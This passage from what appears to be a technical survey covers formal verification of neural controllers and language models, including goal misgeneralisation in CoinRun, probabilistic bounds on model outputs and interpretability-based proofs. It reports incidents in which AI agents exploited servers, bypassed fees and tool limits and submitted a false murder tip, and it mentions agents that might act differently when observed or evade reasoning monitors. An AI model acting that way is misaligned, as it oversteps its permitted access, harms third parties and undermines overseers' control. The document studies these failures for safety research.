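Another approach leaves the camera and the image network out of the proof. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyzes only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and computes which sequences of position estimates keep the aircraft safe. These sequences form a contract for the image network, and the whole system is safe exactly when the network satisfies it.

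They applied this to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes 360-by-200-pixel colour images. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation. With three possible positions across the taxiway and three headings, the contract is a graph with seven states, which took 0.08 seconds to compute. With 101 positions, the graph has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

The contract allows harmless mistakes. If the aircraft is well to the right and pointing right, the network may report that the aircraft is near the centre as long as it reports the heading correctly, because the controller turns left in either case.

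Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the contract. They suggest using the contract to monitor the network's estimates while the aircraft is moving. The monitor cannot observe the true position, so it starts from a known position and calculates later ones from the commands that each estimate produces. This is why its graph has one state for each safe position and heading. If a gust moves the aircraft and the model doesn't include gusts, the monitor will track the wrong position. For both versions of TaxiNet they tested, the probability of violating the contract approached 1 as the number of steps grew, so the aircraft would also need a safe response to a violation.

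### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

When nobody can prove a bound on the model's error, engineers can estimate one from data. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution of errors. For example, engineers might run one step of the real small loop 99 times, record the gap between the real next state and the predicted one each time, and find that the 95th smallest gap is 0.03. If those runs and the next one are interchangeable, the next gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Since 95 of those places are within the bound, the next gap is at most 0.03 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The verifier can then use 0.03 as the limit on the disturbance.

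This guarantee covers a single step. If the steps are independent and each gap has a 95 per cent chance of staying within its bound, the chance that all gaps do so over 50 steps is 7.7 per cent. An agent that makes 20 decisions per second takes 72,000 steps in an hour, and the table shows how quickly even small failure probabilities add up.

| Chance of failure per step | 50 steps | 1,000 steps | 72,000 steps |
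|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | More than 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 6.9% |

Engineers can avoid this accumulation by recording the largest gap in each of 99 complete runs of 50 steps. The resulting bound is wider, but it covers a whole new run with 95 per cent probability. To allow a failure in only one run in a million, they would need at least 999,999 runs.

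The new runs must also resemble the calibration runs. Rain can invalidate the bound if there was none during calibration. A new policy can also invalidate it, because an agent's actions determine which states it visits. An agent that behaved differently when it detected a calibration run would invalidate it too.

Statistical models of perception have similar limits. A companion paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), replaced the camera and TaxiNet with error rates measured on 11,108 images. When the aircraft pointed right, for example, the network recognized this 52 per cent of the time and reported "straight ahead" 38 per cent of the time. A model checker then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

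This calculation assumes that conditions stay the same and that each reading depends only on the aircraft's current position and heading. Real errors can occur several in a row because consecutive images share glare or shadow. If an accident requires three wrong readings in a row and each has a probability of 0.1, the chance is 0.001 if the errors are independent but could be as high as 0.1 if one patch of glare causes all three.

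Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited data, but could do so for only four steps within two hours. The intervals left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never output "right" for the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

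Later work tries to deal with changing conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model of perception for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that checks the guarantee against data from the deployment setting. Both approaches help with conditions that engineers have thought to measure.

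### Rounding in the deployed network

Even if nobody changes the network, the identity condition can fail because exact and floating-point arithmetic can give different results. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find images that contradict a verifier's proofs. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter its classification. From the images within that certified range, they took the one closest to being misclassified and changed its pixels by less than a millionth until rounding errors caused a misclassification. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so they had to search separately for each one.

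This attack works only where the proof has almost no margin. Szász and colleagues describe a more serious problem, in which a network behaves completely differently depending on how the computer rounds. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. In single precision it equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Suppose somebody gives the agent in the small loop an extra term, equal to 0 when this sum is 1 and −2 when the sum is 0. An exact verifier would prove that x stays in [−1, 1], but in single precision the agent would leave the interval in one step from every start. Running the verifier at higher precision would not help unless the deployed network used that precision too.

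One remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 examples, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the examples and a wrong one for 3 per cent. The examples include SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1). It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

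Another remedy is to deploy a network that avoids floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which use a small set of values, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit. The developer then has to verify the quantized network rather than the original, because quantization changes the weights.

### Changes after the proof

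A developer can prepare for retraining or fine-tuning by proving that the specification holds for a range of weights. If the agent in the small loop adds −k ReLU(x), the state stays in [−1, 1] for every k from 0 to 2. Any retraining that keeps k in this range needs no new proof.

Proving that a property holds for every possible fine-tuned version of a large network rarely works, because small weight changes add up. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and fine-tuning changes each weight by 0.001, its output can change by 1. The next layer can amplify that change, so the bounds soon become useless. Verifying the new network from scratch may be easier, especially if a control envelope reduces the task to an open-loop check.

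Memory can invalidate a proof even if the weights stay the same. In the earlier example from Hosseini and colleagues, the memory m never exceeds 2 because it starts at zero and cannot grow. If an agent instead starts its next task with m = 3 left over from another system, it violates the specification immediately. Either the proof has to cover every memory the agent might start with, or the developer has to reset the memory each time. Resetting is simple for a small controller, but it would make an assistant that is supposed to remember earlier work much less useful.

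## Whether a goal can be stated as a property to verify

A proof covers only the formula as written, even if the environment model is accurate and the verified network is the one in use. The specification condition requires that people would accept every trajectory that satisfies the formula. It is easy to judge whether a formula like "x stays in [−1, 1]" meets this condition. But people usually describe alignment in terms of what an agent is trying to do, and it is not obvious how to express that in a formula about positions and speeds.

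### What the certified formulas express

Hosseini and colleagues build their formulas from linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum of state variables with a constant. The operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") specify when these inequalities must hold. In the small loop, □(−1 ≤ x ≤ 1) requires x to stay in its interval, and ◇(−0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.1) requires it to come within 0.1 of zero at some point. The combination ◇□ requires the state to eventually stay in a region permanently, whereas □◇ allows it to leave as long as it always returns.

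Most of the properties that verifiers have proved about neural agents follow one of a few patterns:

| Pattern | Example from earlier sections | Grade of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The gap between two cars never falls below a minimum | First |
| Keep the probability of failure low | Policies in random environments | First |
| Reach | The quadrotor gets to its target altitude | Second |
| Reach and remain | The cart-pole is upright and centred from the eighth second on | Second |
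| Stabilise | A Lyapunov function shrinks at every step | Second |
| Other bounded LTL | The lunar lander's angle is within a limit after a given number of steps | First or second, depending on the formula |

Nothing in the table belongs to the third grade. The car-following formula, for instance, has no variable for the car behind, so a follower that braked hard enough to cause a pile-up would satisfy it. An engineer can add that variable once someone notices the omission.

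### Two goals, one trajectory

Besides missing variables, another difficulty is that agents with different goals can behave identically in the environment model. Suppose an agent starts at position 5 in a corridor that runs from 0 to 10 and takes five steps, each one position to the left or right. In the model, a coin always lies at 10. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just goes right both visit 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, in that order.

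Let M₁ and M₂ be the sets of trajectories that the two agents produce, and let P be the set of trajectories that satisfy some formula. Since M₁ = M₂, it follows that M₁ ⊆ P exactly when M₂ ⊆ P. Every formula about trajectories therefore holds for both agents or for neither, so neither a richer language for describing trajectories nor a faster verifier can distinguish them.

If the model condition holds, the coin is always at 10 in deployment too, and the two agents behave identically there until the horizon. Their different goals matter only when something happens that the model left out. But the third grade of guarantee is about situations that nobody listed, so it depends on which goal the agent has.

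### What trained agents did when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

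The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall, but further experiments showed that "go right" was the better description. The agent also collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar small excess in another agent and suggests that it may come from being good at avoiding monsters and lava. So even with a simple game and full access to the agent, researchers had some trouble saying what the goal was.

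Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In the 2023 work, an agent that kept learning in the changed levels learned to go for the coin, even though it received no reward information there. These results are encouraging, but they come from tests on sampled levels, so an agent that passes could still fail when the coin is in an untested position.

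### Moving the coin in the model

A proof can close that gap. If the environment model lets the coin be anywhere in the corridor, the coin-seeking agent satisfies ◇(x = c), where c is the coin's position, because no position is more than five steps away. The agent that goes right fails whenever c is between 0 and 4, and a verifier would return one of these cases as a counterexample. The formula is the same as before, but with this change to the environment model, only the coin-seeking agent satisfies it.

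A third agent, which heads for the nearest yellow object, also passes the new check, because the coin is the only yellow object in the model. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with much the same ambiguity. It learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding occasions when the red line blocked the way to the gem.

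A verifier could detect this too if the model contained gems and red lines, but somebody would first have to decide which the agent should collect. Langosco and colleagues count the choice as a failure only if people wanted lines and not gems. Training used only yellow lines, which left that question open, and perhaps nobody had thought about it. Each variation added to the model therefore takes more computing time and may also require a decision about what people want.

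The number of variations also grows quickly. If the coin has 20 yes-or-no features that always occur together in the model, separating them gives about a million kinds of object, and the agent might be relying on any combination of features. A verifier with good bounds might cover many of these objects at once, but the engineers would still need a rule for which ones count as coins.

Even in the right environment, an agent with the wrong goal can satisfy a task formula. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and earned rewards only for the chests. The agents trained with too few keys, and when keys were plentiful, they tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests. Such an agent still satisfies the formula "every chest is eventually open" if it opens them all in the end. Adding a deadline to the formula would expose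 the detour if someone set it tight enough.

### Mathematical definitions of a goal

Instead of describing the task, a verifier could try to check a definition of "this agent pursues goal G". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of an observed trajectory τ. One is that the system is a device following some fixed rule d, and the other is that it is an agent pursuing some reward function R. Langosco and colleagues use this comparison in their own definition. It gives the trajectory two probabilities:

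p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules.

The prior η sets how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone looks at the trajectory. The system counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher on average. The posterior probability that its goal is R is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system counts as goal-directed in the changed environment but earns little of the intended reward.

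In the corridor with the coin at 10, "coin" and "right" give the trajectory the same probability, so the posterior equals the prior. If the coin is at 3 instead, and each hypothesis predicts a step towards its goal with probability 0.9, five steps to the right have a probability of 0.59 under "right" and 0.00001 under "coin". Starting from even odds, the posterior for "right" is then above 99.99 per cent. Like the simple formula, the definition distinguishes the two goals very well once the coin is moved.

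A program can compute these sums exactly for a small finite environment, and Langosco and colleagues did so in a gridworld. They also mention that training a new agent on every candidate reward function and recording what it does would be a more realistic way to get p(τ | R), but they consider this intractable.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which is a score instead of a yes or no. It measures how much better one can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. The prediction comes from the most random policy that achieves the same expected utility as the one being scored. In the corridor, each of the five steps is a choice between two directions, so the highest possible score is five bits. With the coin at 10, the agent that goes right gets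 five bits for both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". To certify such a score, a verifier would have to solve a planning problem in the environment model for every U it considers, which is realistic for gridworlds like the one in the paper's experiments.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. For example, if the controls in the corridor were swapped so that "left" moved the agent right, a goal-seeking system would adapt. The paper's method intervenes on different parts of a system and records what adapts, to infer which variables are the agent's decisions and which are its objectives. A verifier could check a finite list of such interventions, with one closed-loop proof for each. But a network with fixed weights can adapt only to changes it observes.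 Any other adaptation happens through retraining, so it depends on the training process, which the verifier doesn't have. The paper's worked examples are causal diagrams with a handful of variables.

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that receive their goals as LTL formulas. If such an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy contains enough information to recover a predictive model of its environment. To recover the model, one has the agent choose between carefully designed pairs of goals and infers probabilities from its choices. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment.

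The recovered model could help with the model condition, since engineers could compare the agent's predictions with their own, but it doesn't reveal the agent's goal. An agent that seeks coins and one that moves right could make identical predictions about where coins lie and what each step does. In the theorem, the user also supplies the goal, so the result doesn't address the harder question of what an agent pursues beyond its instructions.

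### What an agent could achieve

Strategic logics describe what agents are able to achieve. In alternating-time temporal logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) checks such formulas over a limited number of steps. Its agents perceive through a neural network but choose actions by conventional rules, and the verifier translates the whole problem into MILP. The paper tests this method on a version of the aircraft system VerticalCAS.

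These formulas are no better for identifying goals. In the corridor, both agents are able to reach a coin at 3 because both could walk left, but only one does.

But a formula about the operators' abilities can make the agent's goal irrelevant. ⟨⟨operators⟩⟩ □ safe means that the operators have a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the agent does, so a proof of it covers every policy the agent might follow, including one produced by later retraining. Operators with a switch that always works have such a strategy. The formula doesn't imply that they will use the switch in time or recognise when they should, and the guarantee holds only if the model includes every way the agent can influence them.

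### Formulas about the agent's memory

The argument about the corridor applies only to formulas about what happens outside the agent. Hosseini and colleagues write specifications only about environment states, because they are interested in those, but they note that it would be trivial to add the agents' hidden states, which their verifier already tracks.

Suppose a corridor agent stores a number h and moves right if h is above its position and left if h is below. A verifier can prove that the agent moves towards h for every combination of h and position, including values of h that never occur while the coin is at 10. This open-loop check gives a good reason to call h the agent's destination, because it shows what the agent would do if h were different.

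The proof doesn't establish whether h records the position of the coin or of the wall. Both are at 10 in the model, so the ambiguity has moved from the agent's actions to its perception. This is some progress, because engineers can now examine one part of the network with the coin in other places. A further requirement is that nothing else in the network overrides h. A designer can build a small agent that meets these requirements. In a trained network, someone has to find a quantity that plays the role of h, and there may not be one.

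An internal quantity that looks like a goal can also mislead. The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the coin. The actor went right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. A goal inferred from the critic would therefore differ from one inferred from the agent's movements.

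What an agent represents can also differ from what it does outside games. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent stated that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were using the exploit, and concluded that they should continue. A variable representing the agent's knowledge that the exploit was out of scope would presumably have been on throughout.

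The useful formula therefore links the two, such as □(out of scope → stop), with "out of scope" read from the agent's hidden state. Verifying it would require a variable that means "out of scope" in every state the proof covers. Researchers can train detectors to read such properties from a network's activations, but high average accuracy is not enough, because an agent might act in exactly the states where the detector is wrong.

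### Writing the formula before the incident

Großmann argues that almost any harmful outcome can later be described as unintended if nobody fixes the intention in advance. It is fair to test the specification condition by the same standard, taking real incidents and looking for a formula that somebody could have written beforehand.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions by the company's Claude models. The models ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

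In the best-known case, the agent had something close to a written specification. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form with an invented sighting and submitted it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

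These instructions are a list of bad states, so a proof that the agent obeys them would be a guarantee of the first grade. The model left the name and contact fields empty and broke none of the rules, unless a false murder tip counts as "destructive", which is unclear from the word alone. A verifier might well have proved that the agent always obeys the list, and the police would still have received the tip.

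For each of the actions, it is possible to write a formula that would have excluded it:

| Action | Formula that excludes it | Problem with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the police a false tip | Never submit a form | Also rules out search boxes and many harmless example tasks |
| Submitting forms to a government website instead of stopping first | Never submit a form | None for this task |
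| Exploiting a flaw to run commands on a university server | Send only approved kinds of request | Somebody has to list them for every server |
| Querying a state database without paying the fee | Use access tokens only through the page that supplied them | Somebody has to foresee this use of a token |
| Using short links to get around the fetch tool's limits | Apply the limits to the final address | The final address is unknown until somebody follows the link |

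The second row, from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), is the easy case. The agent was supposed to stop before submission, so the right formula could have been written from the start, and the agent's behaviour violated it. A closed-loop proof could in principle exclude this kind of failure.

The other rows are harder because the formulas are either too strict or obvious only in hindsight. A general rule, □(request → authorised), would cover nearly all of them, but a verifier cannot tell from a request whether it is authorised. For example, the token for the state database came from the agency's public dashboard, which presumably uses it whenever somebody opens the page. The same query could then be authorised when it comes from the dashboard but not when it comes from the agent's script.

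It is also hard to formalise what the actions have in common. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Under a simple formula such as □(blocked → stop), an agent would have to stop even when a link is broken, though people want it to try another source. The formula would therefore have to distinguish a restriction from a fault, which depends on what the website's owner intended.

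Checking the agents' goals would probably not have helped either. In a September 2026 assessment of more serious incidents during hacking exercises, Anthropic found that its models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they had been given. On the police tip, Bot Mutiny quotes the company's view that Claude seems to have been producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". If that is right, these agents pursued the assigned task, unlike the one that went right and ignored the coin, and a perfect detector of goals would have found nothing wrong. People also wanted the agents to respect many limits on how to do the task, which nobody had written down.

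Großmann's example of a narrow target is restricting an agent to approved actions. A strict enough list would have blocked almost everything in the table, but also much of what the agents were meant to do. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic doesn't give the share of runs in which such actions occurred. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how often the missing rules matter. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the company thinks clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that users give its models ambiguous tasks every day.

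## What can be proved about language models and agents built on them

Even if somebody had written the right formula for the agent that sent the false police tip, a verifier would have had to prove it about a language model, and most of the methods described so far were designed for much simpler networks. Researchers have proved some properties of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but only for one prompt at a time.

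### How language models differ from controllers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Text is hard to enclose in a simple set. A verifier can put all speeds between 20 and 21 in an interval because each is a possible speed. But replacing one word with another moves the network's input to a different point, and the points in between don't correspond to any text. A box containing both words also contains those points, so a failure found in the box may not occur on any real text. Listing every text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

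Attention makes the bounds looser because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. Linear bounds on products of uncertain quantities are loose, as in the stability proofs for continuous time. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions in the text by multiplying numbers from one position (the query) by numbers from the other (the key). A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average other numbers, called values, from all the positions.

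In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the full distribution could produce any text. No proof can therefore show that the model never writes a certain sentence, and it is more useful to ask how probable the sentence is.

The loop is also much longer than the quadrotor's, which ran its network once per action. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before using a tool runs its network 2,000 times for that one action, so unrolling 50 such actions would take 100,000 copies of the model.

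### Tighter bounds on attention

One approach extends linear bound propagation to attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves the step in which the verifier computes the lowest possible value of the weighted average, given a range for each score.

Suppose three positions have the values −1, 0 and 2, and the exponential of each position's score lies between 1 and 3. Softmax computes each position's weight by dividing its exponential by the sum of all three. The first weight is therefore at most 3/5 and the third is at least 1/7, so the weighted average of the values is at least −3/5 + 2/7, or about −0.31. The average cannot fall that low, because the first weight reaches 3/5 only if the second exponential is 1, while the third weight reaches 1/7 only if the second exponential is 3.

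The true minimum occurs when every exponential is at one end of its range. That leaves eight combinations, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that only four need checking. The verifier sorts the positions by value, sets the exponentials of the lowest few to their maximum and sets the rest to their minimum:

| Exponentials at their maximum | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| First | −0.20 |
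| First and second | −0.14 |
| All three | 0.33 |

The exact minimum is −0.20. With 128 positions, the method checks 129 combinations instead of 2¹²⁸. No sound method can get a tighter bound from separate score ranges, so improving the bound would require tracking how the scores depend on each other.

The experiments used small image classifiers that treat patches of an image as tokens. For a classifier that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the new method raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust to changes of up to 0.03 in each pixel from 20 to 78 per cent. For a classifier of all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1 to only 1.2 per cent. Bounds loosen with depth, and these models have a single attention block, while large language models have dozens.

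### Searching the likely responses to one prompt

For a fixed prompt, the possible responses form a tree that branches at each token. Running the model once on any partial response gives the exact probability of every next token, so a verifier can explore the tree without bounding anything inside the network. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) explores this tree to calculate sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a property.

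Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's private email address, and the property is that the response doesn't reveal it. For simplicity, the address is a single token. The verifier always continues from the most probable text it hasn't settled yet:

| Run of the model | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Undecided | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first token is "Sorry" (0.7), the address (0.2) or something else (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
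| 2. After "Sorry", the response ends with probability 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 3. After the address, the response ends with probability 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 to 0.84 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that the verifier has found acceptable, and the upper bound adds the probability of all undecided responses. After three runs, the probability of an acceptable response is certainly between 63 and 84 per cent. If a developer requires at least 90 per cent, the prompt has failed and the search can stop.

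Wadhwa and colleagues applied the 90 per cent threshold to five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The tasks checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with responses limited to 16 tokens in the email task and 32 in the other two. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, the verifier proved that 279 of 300 toxicity prompts fell below the threshold and one met it, leaving 20 undecided. In the code task, 155 fell below it, 25 met it and 120 stayed undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. With the same budget, random sampling proved that only 34 of the toxicity prompts fell below the threshold, partly because drawing the same response twice adds no information.

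Model size matters little here because the verifier only has to run the model, but response length matters far more. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, even the most likely text has a probability below 0.001, the cutoff for the search in the toxicity and code tasks. If every response were longer than 66 tokens, the search would end without completing any of them, and the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

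The specification is also limited to what a program can check. In the toxicity task, a text counts as toxic if another neural network gives it, or any prefix of it, a score of at least 0.5.

Each result covers one prompt, so changing a single word requires a new search. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results by drawing prompts at random from a collection of requests combined with adversarial instructions. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the email collection are risky for each of the five models. This statistical bound applies only to that collection, and users may write prompts unlike any in it.

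The same search can test whether an answer follows from the model's written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning texts from two models and bounded the probability of an insecure answer after each text. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

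Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) present a method for finding harmful responses in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. The method compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples and uses the difference to steer the search. This steering may be unreliable, but the total probability of the harmful responses it finds is always a lower bound on the probability of harm. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. Ordinary sampling gives only weak evidence of safety. If all of 1,000 sampled responses are harmless, the standard calculation shows with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of harm is below 0.53 per cent, which would still allow about 5,000 harmful responses in a million.

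### Model checking the responses

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, turn the tree of possible responses into a Markov chain, a graph with probabilities on its arrows. An existing model checker can then check how the text develops, for example by computing the probability that a readability score stays above some level throughout. To limit the graph's size, they keep only the most likely tokens at each step and send the remaining probability to a state where the text stops.

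The tests covered models with up to 7 billion parameters, each generating between two and ten tokens from four short openings. For the opening "The player won because" and five generated tokens, the graph for Mistral-7B had about 255,000 states. Building and checking it took over 13 hours and gave a probability of 3.65 per cent that the text leans male.

This number is exact for the reduced graph but not for the model. The graph was meant to keep the tokens that make up 80 per cent of the probability at each step. If it kept exactly that share, about a third of the total probability would remain after five steps, and the true probability could be from 3.65 to about 71 per cent. Wadhwa and colleagues also discard unlikely tokens, but they add the discarded probability to the upper bound, so their result is sound for the full model.

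Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with synonyms. The probability of male-leaning text was much higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock". A proof about one prompt may therefore be a poor guide even to prompts with nearly the same meaning.

### Translating a model into an automaton

To cover many prompts at once, a verifier could translate the model into something simpler, such as a weighted automaton, which stores a short list of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed matrix for each token it reads. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation for one-layer transformers.

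They first rewrite attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. For a given query, the output is one sum divided by another, and both sums can be updated as each token arrives. The paper's formula divides by the second sum twice, but this is easy to correct. The query comes from the last token, however, so each possible last token needs its own pair of sums.

The next step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on that beginning and ending joined. If all the rows are combinations of a few basic ones, a small automaton can reproduce the whole table. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table has about 10²⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say that the table's growth has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

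Jiang and colleagues also verified stand-ins for transformers, in their case C-RASP programs. They say existing translations into C-RASP start only from certain idealized transformers, so a proof about such a program doesn't apply to a trained language model.

### Proofs based on understanding the network

Researchers who know how a network works may be able to prove something about it with far fewer calculations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to gain this knowledge by working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this approach on small transformers that find the largest number in a list.

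Suppose a network is trained to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running it on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists would prove its accuracy exactly. If researchers discover that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that gets the most, they can prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all the lists without running each one. They check how strongly each number draws attention compared with each other number, which takes only 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, and then check the copying separately.

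Such a proof doesn't require anyone to trust the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations. A program takes the weights and the explanation and computes a worst-case bound. A faithful explanation gives a tight bound quickly, and a poor one gives a loose bound or takes longer. Later papers by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues also use this method.

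The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the leftover weights contribute 1,000 small terms to an output, each −0.01 or 0.01. If the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically around 0.3. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 10. The 2024 paper reports that such errors compound even in its one-layer, attention-only transformers.

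*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gets further by changing the network. The task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani first tried to extract the circuit responsible, the few components and connections that perform the task, from a language model the size of GPT-2 (2019). A circuit for the similar task of closing brackets got 255 of 256 new prompts right, and no version was exact until it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

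Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could check:

1. Train a model of this size with attention and activation functions made of linear pieces.
2. Remove the layers that rescale the network's internal numbers, with some further training.
3. Replace the attention heads that matter for quotation marks with short programs that decide which earlier token to look at.
4. Adjust only the weights that carry information through those programs.

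The final circuit has three connections and one such program. Somani proved that it chooses the right quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list, and that each connection is necessary for some of them. The choice also stays the same if every number in the circuit's last internal vector changes by up to 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds.

As Somani points out, running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to show that its choices are right. The proof adds the guarantee about internal changes, of which there are infinitely many. But the proof applies to a circuit with the rest of the network switched off, and the full model can use other routes. Before the final adjustment, the model was still correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two replaced heads disabled. If a harmful behaviour had a backup route like this, proving one circuit harmless would not rule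 the behaviour out.

Better explanations would not satisfy the specification condition either. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that methods for understanding a network's mechanisms don't directly address how it ought to behave.

### Estimating rare failures without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating how often a model fails instead of seeking a worst-case proof. Its *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) calls this approach heuristic argument. The estimator treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. It would assume that the 1,000 leftover terms mostly cancel, but the estimate would change if someone showed that 500 of them always have the same sign. New information could not overturn a proof in this way.

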